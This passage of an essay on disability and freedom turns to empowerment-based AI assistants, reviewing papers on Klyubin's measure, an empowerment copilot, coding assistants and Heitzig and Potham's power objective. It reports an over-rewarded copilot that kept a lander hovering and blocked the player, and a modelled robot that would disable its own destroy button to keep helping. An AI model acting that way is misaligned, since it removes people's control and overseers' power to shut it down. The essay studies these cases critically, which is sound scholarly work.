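They propose rights to take part in social life, to contribute as a citizen and to contest decisions. The first could require expensive changes to buildings and workplaces. They say it justifies these changes in principle, whatever the cost, though in practice governments will have to balance competing claims. They also say support must not deprive people of equal status, for instance by making them present themselves as needy to get it. Sépulchre's *Disability, Justice and Freedom as Non-Domination* (2022) makes a similar case. She starts from Hirschmann's claim that disability rights should rest on freedom rather than the distribution of resources, and argues that non-domination lets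 us defend these rights as matters of justice rather than charity or privileges.

The republican account works better when someone has power over a disabled person than when nobody does. If Leila is too weak to sit up and lives among people who respect her and answer to her, nobody dominates her, but she still can't go to the meeting. De Wispelaere and Casassas would have to call this a misfortune rather than a lack of freedom. O'Shea argues in *Civic Republican Disability Justice* (2018) that justice for disabled people requires both the absence of oppressive relationships and certain capabilities. He is therefore admitting that the republican idea of freedom leaves out something important, although one can accept this and still decline to call the missing part freedom.

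Other people's expectations can also affect what a disabled person wants. De Wispelaere and Casassas observe that disabled people often have to adjust to what others think they can do, or even should want. Suppose everyone around Leila has always assumed that public meetings are not for people like her, and she has never thought of going to one. The hall has a ramp, she has a good wheelchair and no one would stop her. A strict negative theorist finds no obstacle, and neither does an ability theorist who asks only whether she would succeed if she tried. Drawing on feminist work about how society shapes people's desires, Hirschmann argues that because other people can influence desires in this way, we need an idea of positive liberty to fully understand disabled people's freedom.

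This is positive liberty in something like Berlin's sense, because it concerns whether Leila's wishes are her own. His warning that the idea can be used to justify coercion therefore applies. Disabled people have too often had others claim to know what they really want. If Leila says she would rather stay at home, a carer who blames society for her preference could end up overruling her for the sake of her freedom. It is safer to make the alternatives real and familiar to her and then accept her answer.

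### Does unfreedom mean a worse life?

Many disabled people would object to Ladan's "lower baseline liberty" for a different reason. If impairment makes people unfree, and freedom is a large part of a good life, then it seems to follow that disabled people have worse lives. Under the medical model, they are victims of a tragedy who deserve pity, and many of them reject that view as false and insulting.

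One reply is that only the surroundings make disabled people unfree, never the impairment. This reply fits the case of the steps, but it raises a problem in the case of the muscle disease. If Leila's weakness does not reduce her freedom, the brace does not increase it, and she cannot ask for the brace on the grounds that it would make her freer.

A better reply is that having less freedom in some respect need not make a life worse. Someone with fewer options may use them better, enjoy them more or never want the ones she lacks. WHO expects most people to need assistive products at some point, especially as they age. Many people could not drive or read a classroom board without glasses, yet nobody thinks their lives are defective. Evidently people do not pity inability by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) remarks, disability is far from the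 only way in which people lack capacity.

The ability theorist should still give up Ladan's claim that people with permanent disabilities have less overall liberty than their able-bodied counterparts "at any and all times", because liberty depends too much on people's surroundings. A wheelchair user with a good income in a city full of lifts and level pavements can probably do more than a poor man with healthy legs in a village that floods for half the year. Even when two people are otherwise alike, an impairment may lead one to learn things that the other never does, such as sign language, which lets two deaf friends talk across a noisy room or through a closed window. The theorist can more accurately say that a given impairment removes certain options in a given place, which implies nothing about the value of anyone's life.

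The way other people remove an obstacle can still be insulting. The council could build a ramp, or it could pay two porters to carry Leila up the steps whenever she rings a bell. If the porters always came, she would get to every meeting either way. Most people in her position would want the ramp, partly so that they could come and go without asking. An ability theorist can explain this by saying that the ramp also gives her the ability to arrive unannounced and leave early. But if she would also find it humiliating to be carried past her neighbours, the theorist has to appeal to her standing among them as well as to what she can do.

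## How empowerment-based AI measures what a person can do

A council can build Leila a ramp without knowing which meetings she wants to attend. Some AI researchers similarly design assistants to raise a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much her actions can determine what happens next. These assistants do not guess her goal, whereas the more common approach is to infer it from her behaviour and then help her reach it.

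### Counting outcomes in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of control that would suit any creature or machine that can sense and act. They treated the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. A person puts in an action, and something comes out that she can observe. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information she could send through it:

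empowerment(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*)

- *s* is the present state of the world.
- *A* is the action she takes, or a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps.
- *S′* is the state she observes afterwards.
- *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*) is the *mutual information* between *A* and *S′*, starting from *s*. It is the amount by which learning her actions would reduce our uncertainty about the result, in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.
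- "max" means that we try every way of assigning probabilities to her possible actions and keep the highest value.

If each action has one certain result, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results a person can bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a survey also called *Empowerment*. Suppose a woman in a hallway can go through four doors into four different rooms. If we ignore the option of staying where she is, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a heavy box blocks one door, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a robot that moves the box brings it back to 2. A fifth door into one of the same rooms would not increase her empowerment. If she is too ill to move, only one result is possible and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, however many doors are open.

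Unreliable results lower the score. Suppose there are two rooms, and nine times in ten her wheelchair goes to the one she steers towards. Otherwise it goes to the other. A perfectly reliable wheelchair would give her 1 bit, but this one gives her about 0.53. If it went to a random room however she steered, it would give her 0 bits.

Empowerment can also be measured over several steps. On an open grid, someone who can take up to five steps can reach any of 61 squares, which gives 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a corridor, she can reach only six squares, which gives 2.6 bits. Because the formula takes the maximum over her possible ways of acting, the score, like Sen's capability, depends on what she could do rather than what she does.

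### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), ran the first experiment in which an empowerment-based assistant helped real people. They began with a simulated person on a grid, boxed in by four heavy blocks. A robot could move the blocks but could not see which square she wanted to reach. When the robot inferred her goal from a list of two squares that included the right one, she always got there, in an average of 2.6 steps. When the list left out the right square, she succeeded only 55% of the time, because the robot sometimes put a block on her goal, and she then stood beside it and gave the robot no further clue. A robot that raised her empowerment instead got her there every time but more slowly, in 4.8 steps.

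Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's inputs but could not see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land successfully and 50 with one also rewarded for empowerment. Half the players used one copilot first and half the other, and nobody knew how the two differed. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot.

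Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so Du and colleagues used a substitute. At each moment, the program simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Rewarding this variety made the copilot steady the craft and slow it down, which gave the player time to steer. When the researchers gave the reward too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering and prevented the player from landing, because a landed craft has no other positions to reach.

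The players also rated their control over the lander on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. There is therefore only weak evidence that the players felt more in control with the empowerment copilot, though there is good evidence that they landed more often.

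### From possible influence to actual influence

Exact empowerment is hard to compute because of the "max", which requires a search through everything a person might do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped it. Their *effective empowerment* uses the choices that the person actually tends to make:

effective empowerment = E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ) ]

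*t* counts the steps from 0 onwards, *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, and *a*ₜ is the person's action at that step. *s*⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. The mutual information *I* measures how much we can learn about that future state from her present action, and Σ adds this up over all the steps. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight and sets how far ahead *s*⁺ tends to be. E is the average over the ways events might go, given how the person and the assistant behave.

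Leaving out the "max" can change the result. If the woman in the hallway always goes to the kitchen, we learn nothing new from seeing her action, so her effective empowerment is 0 bits. Klyubin's measure still gives 2 bits, because she could have entered any of four rooms. If she went to each room equally often, both measures would give 2 bits.

Myers and colleagues tested an assistant trained on this measure in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a program that imitated human players. They compared it with an assistant that inferred the partner's aims, with Du and colleagues' method and with a helper that acted at random. The average scores were:

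| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring aims | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant did best in every kitchen. But the older methods were weak competition, since the random helper beat both of them in the Cramped Room and, in the other two kitchens, roughly matched the one that inferred aims. A program that copies human players stood in for people, and it may not behave as they do.

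The same researchers proved that raising effective empowerment also raises a guaranteed minimum for how well the person does on average, provided the measure looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that she could eventually reach any state and that her aims are spread evenly over all of them. Real aims favor some states over others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them far fewer options for holidays. An assistant designed only to maximize their options might try to hinder them.

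### Writing only the obvious part

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. When she writes a routine passage, the next words are easy to predict, so her typing tells us little about how the program will turn out. An assistant can empower her by writing the routine part and stopping where she has a real choice to make.

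The training data for such an assistant came from existing programs, each cut off at a random point. A language model estimated how likely the text after the cut was, and the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, about 80% in the simulations. The training required no human ratings of the suggestions.

Eighteen programmers each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was the same model without the empowerment training, limited to short suggestions. Neither the programmers nor the researcher with them knew which was which.

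- 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant.
- They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's.
- After accepting a suggestion, they deleted an average of 9.6 characters of the empowerment assistant's text and 12.9 of the other's.
- The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, and the other made about 333, which were also nearly twice as long.

People therefore preferred an assistant that interrupted them less and left them less to undo. Its suggestions were also ranked as more relevant by 61% of participants, but the sample was so small that this could easily be chance.

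The larger claim comes from a simulation in which a second language model played the programmer and tried to solve 554 competition problems. Ellis and colleagues report that their method raised its success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In the comparison closest to that average, the simulated programmer solved 28.2% of the problems with the empowerment assistant and 9.7% with an assistant trained always to write the next 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the same assistant model without training, it solved 17.0%. The gain over the untrained model is therefore about 66%, which is still large.

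### The chance of attaining many goals

A person can have a lot of influence and still be unable to get what she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can connect her to one of two sets of controls. The first is a board of seven switches that do nothing she cares about. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, and her empowerment is 9 bits. With the second set she can attain any of her four goals for certain, but only 13 courses of events are possible, so her empowerment is 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises Klyubin's empowerment will therefore connect her to the switches.

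Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by building goals into the measure, an idea they take partly from Sen. A goal, for them, is any set of states of the world that a person might want, and they consider a wide range of goals without asking which one she has. They first define her capability *C* for each goal *g*, starting from the present state:

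- If the state already satisfies *g*, then *C* = 1.
- If events have ended without reaching *g*, then *C* = 0.
- Otherwise, *C* is the average of its values in the states that might come next, multiplied by a number *γ* slightly below 1.

So *C* is the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a small deduction for delay. They then combine the goals into a single score for her power:

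power = log₂ Σ *C*ᶻ

Σ adds up *C*ᶻ over all possible goals. The exponent *z*, which they write as the Greek letter zeta, must be greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. They suggest 2. Ignoring delay, and counting only the rooms as goals, four rooms that she can certainly reach give log₂ 4 = 2 bits and three give 1.58, as before. If she has only an even chance of reaching each of the four, then with *z* = 2 her power is log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Two rooms that she can certainly reach would give her more power, 1 bit.

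They listed conditions that a measure of power should meet and proved that these conditions determine the form of the score. For instance, renaming the goals must not change her score, and neither must adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining. The form of *C* is less secure, because their conditions allow several options, from which they chose the simplest.

The probabilities come from a model of how she would behave if she had each goal, including her mistakes. Counting her mistakes affects how many options a robot would offer her. Suppose she picks the item she wants 88% of the time from a menu of two, 60% of the time from a menu of six and 28% of the time from a menu of twenty. With *z* = 2, her power is 0.6 bits with two items, 1.1 with six and 0.6 with twenty. Heitzig and Potham's robot would offer her about six, while a robot that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would keep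 adding items.

Raising one person's empowerment can lower another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids on which an assistant moved boxes to raise one user's effective empowerment while a bystander pursued her own goals. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the set-up, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than she would have had beside a comparison assistant, such as one acting at random. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine people's scores so that losses to the least powerful weigh most. With one setting of their formula, if four people have 1 bit of empowerment each and one loses it, no gain to the other three can make up for the loss.

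The evidence consists of proofs about simplified situations, with experiments left to a companion paper. In one situation, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot would ask her to confirm once before acting. In another, she has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. For most parameter values, the robot would leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to her.

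### Whether any of this measures freedom

The experiments mostly measured success at a task the researchers had chosen. Success is a poor guide to how much a person can do, because an assistant may succeed by doing the task for her. A copilot that could see the flags and landed the craft by itself would easily have beaten Du and colleagues' copilot, but the player would have controlled nothing. Du and colleagues also asked players about control, which comes closer to measuring freedom, but they asked only how players felt about one game, and the answers were inconclusive.

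Preference is no better a guide to what a person can do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. The 78% who preferred Ellis and colleagues' assistant may well have had good reasons, but their preference does not show that they could do more with it.

The formulas are designed to count what a person can do, at least in simplified worlds, but none of these studies counted what real people could do before and after receiving help. Klyubin's formula measures how many different results a person could bring about, effective empowerment measures how much her usual choices affect the future, and Heitzig and Potham's formula measures how reliably she could attain what she might want. All three measure ability or influence, so whether they also measure freedom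 depends on whether ability is freedom.

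## Which side of the dispute empowerment-based AI takes

Suppose a woman is in a hall with four exits that lead to four different places. She can reach whichever she likes, so her empowerment is 2 bits, as it was in the hallway with four doors. Then she loses the use of the fourth exit in one of these ways:

- Rocks fall and block it.
- A guard stands in front of it and will not let her pass.
- It leads to a railway platform, and the staff turn her back because she can't pay the fare.
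- It is at the top of a steep flight of stairs, and she has injured her knee.

Each time, she can still reach three places, and her empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits. The last column of this table counts exits as Steiner would, leaving out only those that another person prevents her from using:

| What closes the fourth exit | Empowerment | Exits she is able to use | Exits other people leave open to her |
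|---|---|---|---|
| Rockfall | 1.58 bits | 3 | 4 |
| Guard | 1.58 bits | 3 | 3 |
| Fare | 1.58 bits | 3 | 3, if Cohen is right about money |
| Injury | 1.58 bits | 3 | 4 |

Empowerment follows the second column of numbers in every row. It depends on whether there is an obstacle, not on where the obstacle came from, just as freedom does for ability theorists.

Heitzig and Potham build this into their measure with an axiom that a person's capability to attain a goal depends only on the probabilities of the different ways events might go. Goals she has no chance of attaining add nothing to her score, so in all four cases her score is the same as if the fourth exit had never existed. Partial obstacles that are equally likely to block her also give equal scores. Her score on a given day is about 1.59 bits whether the guard leaves his post one day in ten or the rocks leave a gap one day in ten.

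The source of an obstacle can still matter indirectly, because it affects what is likely to happen next. An injured knee may heal, and a guard who has closed one exit may close another. A robot that plans ahead would take this into account, but if a person's prospects are the same in both cases, the empowerment scores are also the same.

Because the model includes other people's actions, a programmer could also use it to find the source of the woman's inability to leave. She could run it with the guard in place and again with him standing aside, and see whether the exit becomes usable. This is close to Kramer's question of whether the woman would still be unable to leave if not for what others do. Under the axiom, however, the answer doesn't affect the woman's score.

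Empowerment depends on who brings a result about. Yang and colleagues contrast it with measures of reachability, which capture only whether a state can still occur. If an assistant picked one of the four places at random each day and carried the woman there whatever she did, all four would still be reachable, but her empowerment would be 0 bits.

### What counts as being able

Ability theorists have to decide whether a person can do something that she doesn't know how to do or could never bring herself to do. The three empowerment formulas imply different answers. Garnett's prisoner can press any keys on her cell's combination lock but doesn't know the combination. Klyubin's formula covers every possible sequence of actions, including the correct combination, so it counts the corridor outside as within her reach. Heitzig and Potham's formula uses a model of what she would do if she wanted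 to get out. She would almost certainly fail, so it counts the corridor as almost entirely out of her reach. The two formulas differ in the same way about a woman with a phobia of roads.

Effective empowerment, which is calculated from the choices a person tends to make, has the same problem with the contented slave as Berlin's first definition of liberty. If the woman in the hall always leaves by the first exit, her effective empowerment there is 0 bits, and it is still 0 bits if an assistant locks the other three. The assistant is therefore not penalized for locking doors when the person has settled habits. Yang and colleagues, who use this version, illustrate it with two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They say the one with the key has more empowerment even if she chooses to stay. That is true under Klyubin's formula, but under the formula for effective empowerment,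 a key she never uses adds nothing.

At first, the formulas also give Steiner's result that threats don't reduce freedom. If the guard lets the woman through and fines her afterwards, she can still reach four places and has 2 bits. The fine changes this number only if the description of the world includes her money. If it does, and she can also give her money away, then without the fine she can end up in any of the four places, with or without money, which makes eight results and 3 bits. With the fine she can't be in the fourth place and still have her money, which leaves seven results and about 2.81 bits. This is Carter's solution to the same problem, since he also counts combinations of actions.

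### Three losses that the score does not show

Suppose the woman uses a wheelchair and will never be able to climb stairs. The hall also has a staircase, and an assistant puts up a sign forbidding her, and only her, to use it. She already could not reach the upper floor, so her score stays at 2 bits. If she had some chance of recovering, a robot that planned ahead would count a lock on the staircase as a small loss, but because she has none, it counts no loss.

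An ability theorist would also say that the sign leaves her as free as before, but he can still condemn it as an insult, as Cohen did with the ban on going to Australia. A robot that chooses its actions by the score alone has no other reason to object to the sign.

If the assistant locks one of the four exits and opens two new ones, she has five places to go. Her score rises to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, even though she has lost an exit she could have used. Steiner might agree that she has more freedom in total, but he would also say that the assistant has made her unfree to use the locked exit.

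The score also doesn't depend on which exit the assistant locks, because renaming the goals doesn't change it. The locked exit could lead to her home and the new ones to broom cupboards. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely she is to have it, and updating the weights as the assistant learns more about her. If going home counted three times as much as going anywhere else, locking that exit and opening two others would lower the total from 6 to 5, and her score would fall with it. But the assistant could still lock any exit it thought she didn't care about, and it would have to guess her goals, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

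The third loss concerns power that nobody uses. If the assistant controls the locks on all four exits, answers to no one and never locks any of them, her score is 2 bits, the same as if she held the keys herself. Republicans would say she is unfree, like the woman whose neighbour keeps a key to her door. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot might gain more power than the people it empowers, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. They call it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is growing as well. For a republican it is a problem, because the robot's power over people matters even while they benefit from it.

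An earlier version of the measure partly accounts for unchecked power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the robot assumes that a person plans for the worst it might do, short of breaking its binding commitments. If the robot has made no commitment about the locks, it models the woman as expecting to find any exit shut. She then has no reason to prefer one exit to another, so she picks at random and gets where she wants one time in four. With the paper's suggested exponent of 2, her score is log₂ (4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. If the robot commits never to lock an exit, her score rises to 2 bits, so it has a strong incentive to make that commitment.

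This is only a partial answer to the republican. Heitzig and Potham say they make the assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. The robot's power lowers her score only by making her hesitate, so if she trusted it completely, she would have 2 bits either way. The robot also chooses its own commitments. These might satisfy Hayek, who thought predictable general rules leave us free, but Pettit would ask who can hold the robot to account.

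In the later paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot's model could include a small chance, at every step, that the robot becomes permanently corrupt and starts to reduce people's power. At 1% a day, the robot would calculate a probability of about 63% that it will turn against the woman within a hundred days, which is a good reason to give her the keys now. This reason comes closer to the republican concern, because it depends on what the robot could do to her if it stopped being benevolent. However, on this reasoning unchecked power is bad only in proportion to the risk of abuse, while Pettit thinks that she is unfree even if abuse is very unlikely.

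### Raising power and raising freedom

Someone who says that an assistant increases people's freedom because it increases their empowerment is relying on an argument like this:

1. The assistant raises a person's score.
2. A higher score means that she can do more.
3. So the assistant gives her more power.
4. Anyone who can do more is freer.
5. So the assistant makes her freer.

Hayek could accept the first three steps, because he never denied that people can gain power. He would object at step 4, because he denied that power is liberty. Some ability theorists might object there too, because step 4 assumes that we can add freedoms up, so that two new exits make up for a locked one. Someone who equates freedom with ability but distrusts such sums can say that the woman is now free to go to two new places and no longer free to go to an old one, without saying whether she is freer overall.

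Those who reject step 4 may still accept the conclusion in particular cases. Steiner can agree that she is freer if the assistant persuades the guard to leave, but not if it clears away the rocks. To know whether an assistant has made people freer in Steiner's sense, we need to know which obstacles it removed, and the score does not include this.

The researchers mostly use words that suit the third step better than the fifth. Du and colleagues write about people's autonomy and their ability to control their environment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which introduced effective empowerment, compares its assistant to a parent who helps a child flourish without deciding what outcome is best, and describes the aim as increasing people's influence. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a person's "ability to effect desired changes in the environment". Yang and colleagues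 write about agency, and Heitzig and Potham about power and capability.

Heitzig and Potham cite Sen for the view that we have a duty to empower people, especially those with little power, because doing so has good consequences. They also name his capability approach as the inspiration for a measure based on attaining goals. Although the book they cite is *Development as Freedom*, they call the quantity they define power, so Hayek's objection to calling power freedom doesn't apply.

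"Autonomy" is a riskier word because it often means governing oneself, which is closer to Berlin's positive liberty. *Who's in Charge?* uses "empowerment" in a similar way. It defines a person as empowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are accurate, her value judgements are really her own and her actions fit her values. Even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. If an assistant convinces the woman in the hall that the fourth exit is closed when it is open, it has disempowered her by this definition, although Klyubin's formula still gives her 2 bits. If the exit really is closed and she knows it, she may be fully empowered by this definition, although Klyubin's formula gives her only 1.58 bits. A company that says its assistant empowers people could therefore mean it in either sense.

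### Counting options in economics

Some economists do say they are measuring freedom, and their measures also leave out the source of constraints. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) reviews this work. The simplest method, which Pattanaik and Xu analysed in 1990, is to count a person's options. If each option is certain to lead to a different result, this method and empowerment rank any two people the same way.

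Fayard and colleagues associate simply counting options with negative freedom, and giving valuable options more weight with positive freedom. The first association is doubtful. Steiner counts the options that other people do not close off, whereas the sets that Fayard and colleagues discuss contain the options a person can attain. A rockfall that blocks a road shrinks such a set as much as a guard who blocks it. Counting the options in the set therefore measures negative freedom only where other people are the only obstacles.

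Another difficulty is that counting options ignores how varied they are. Ten ways of walking to work are more options than one way of walking and one of cycling, but they seem to offer less choice. Empowerment avoids this by counting results, but it then ignores too many differences between options. If we record only where the person ends up, both sets score 0 bits, because she arrives at work whatever she does.

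Fayard and colleagues propose a measure of freedom that accounts for both the variety and the value of a person's options. It leaves out any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, such as hopping to work on one leg when one could walk. By this measure, a government that banned hopping to work would not reduce anyone's freedom.

### Adding status to the model

A defender of empowerment could reply that programmers can include permissions and status in the measure. Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world, and a state can include a record of the past. They already suggest treating different histories of the robot's commitments as different states. Programmers could therefore make the state record whether anyone has locked the woman out, and add not having been locked out as a goal alongside reaching each of the four places she might want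 to go.

With four open exits, she now has five attainable goals and 2.32 bits. If the assistant locks one exit and opens two, she can reach five places but loses the new goal of not being locked out, so she still has 2.32 bits. The assistant no longer gains anything by locking the exit. But if it opened three new exits, she would have six attainable goals and 2.58 bits. Not being locked out is therefore worth one exit in this model. A programmer could make it worth a hundred exits by adding a hundred such goals.

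Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the score, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal, but then whoever decides which states to distinguish in the model is also choosing the goals.

A deeper problem is that a goal the present state already satisfies gets the full value of 1, even if the person did nothing to bring it about. Permission to climb the stairs is something she has rather than something she can do, so if we count it, the score no longer measures only power. Cohen similarly objected to counting what a baby gains from being fed as an increase in its freedom.

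### Forbidding interference

The alternative is to leave the score alone and limit what the robot may do to raise it. Heitzig and Potham describe a limit under which a robot would serve whoever is instructing it but could not take any action expected to lower long-term human power below its present level. The robot could still lock the fourth exit, because locking one exit and opening two raises the total. Yang and colleagues detect disempowerment by comparing assistants, and this comparison misses the locked exit for the same reason.

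A rule that did protect the exit would have to apply to each option separately. For example, it might forbid the robot to take away anything a person could have done if the robot had stayed idle. This would suit those who see non-interference as something we owe one another rather than a good to maximise. But a robot standing in a corridor takes away somebody's option of standing there. Its designers would have to decide whether accidental obstruction counts, whether the robot must be able to foresee it, and whether leaving a snowdrift in place counts, which means choosing between the intention, causal and responsibility tests. They would also need another baseline once people had come to rely on the robot, since its idleness would then close options too.

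### Coercion and domination as separate wrongs

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from Sen's work and that of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. What they call a person's freedom is, like Sen's capability, a set of options, so rocks, guards, fares and injured knees can all shrink it. Her *real freedom* is the part of the set in which she stays above a minimum level of certain basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over her surroundings. An interaction with her is permissible only if:

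- it leaves her some real freedom, and
- for each of the best lives open to her by her own standards, it leaves her one that is at least as good.

The source of a constraint matters because the word "interaction" covers only what other people or AI systems do, so a rockfall can reduce a person's freedom but can't be impermissible. Under the second condition, the assistant may not lock the exit that leads to her home unless it gives her something she values as much, but it may lock one that makes no difference to the lives she values most. Opening two broom cupboards would be at most a "weak" benefit, because it wouldn't help her do anything that matters to her.

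London and Heidari also say that unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination are each "an independent moral wrong". Sen took the same view of the thugs in the park.

London and Heidari's account of paternalism gives a different result from Heitzig and Potham's measure. Heitzig and Potham's robot would hesitate to give a person anything she might hurt herself with, because an injury would reduce her power later. It might therefore lock an exit that led to a dangerous cliff path. London and Heidari would allow this only if the robot knew what she would choose on reflection, she was ignorant of some fact that would change her mind, nobody could tell her in time, and the lock was a proportionate response. An experienced climber who knew the risks could go out.

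Their account of coercion is less clear. They say that a person coerces someone only if he has no independent right to restrict her, which would mean that a guard in a just prison coerces nobody. Elsewhere they say that the guard does coerce the prisoners but doesn't wrong them. The second version is better, because it lets us agree that the guard is coercing people before we argue about whether he is permitted to.

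London and Heidari define domination as having enough power over a person's information or circumstances that she will do what one wants regardless of her own values. An assistant that could close off her options but never does may fit this definition, yet it breaks neither of the two conditions, because it leaves her options as they were. London and Heidari overlook this case because they think domination always breaks one of the conditions unless the choice at stake is trivial. Their list of separate wrongs is more useful than they suggest, because it can include a wrong that doesn't affect what a person is able to do.

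Heitzig and Potham object that a robot would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply a framework like London and Heidari's, and that the list of basic capabilities is hard to compile. These are good reasons not to train a robot on the framework, but London and Heidari don't propose to. They expect automating their conditions to be technically and ethically difficult, and they offer them as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists. Before building an assistant, its designers could use this vocabulary to ask who should have control.
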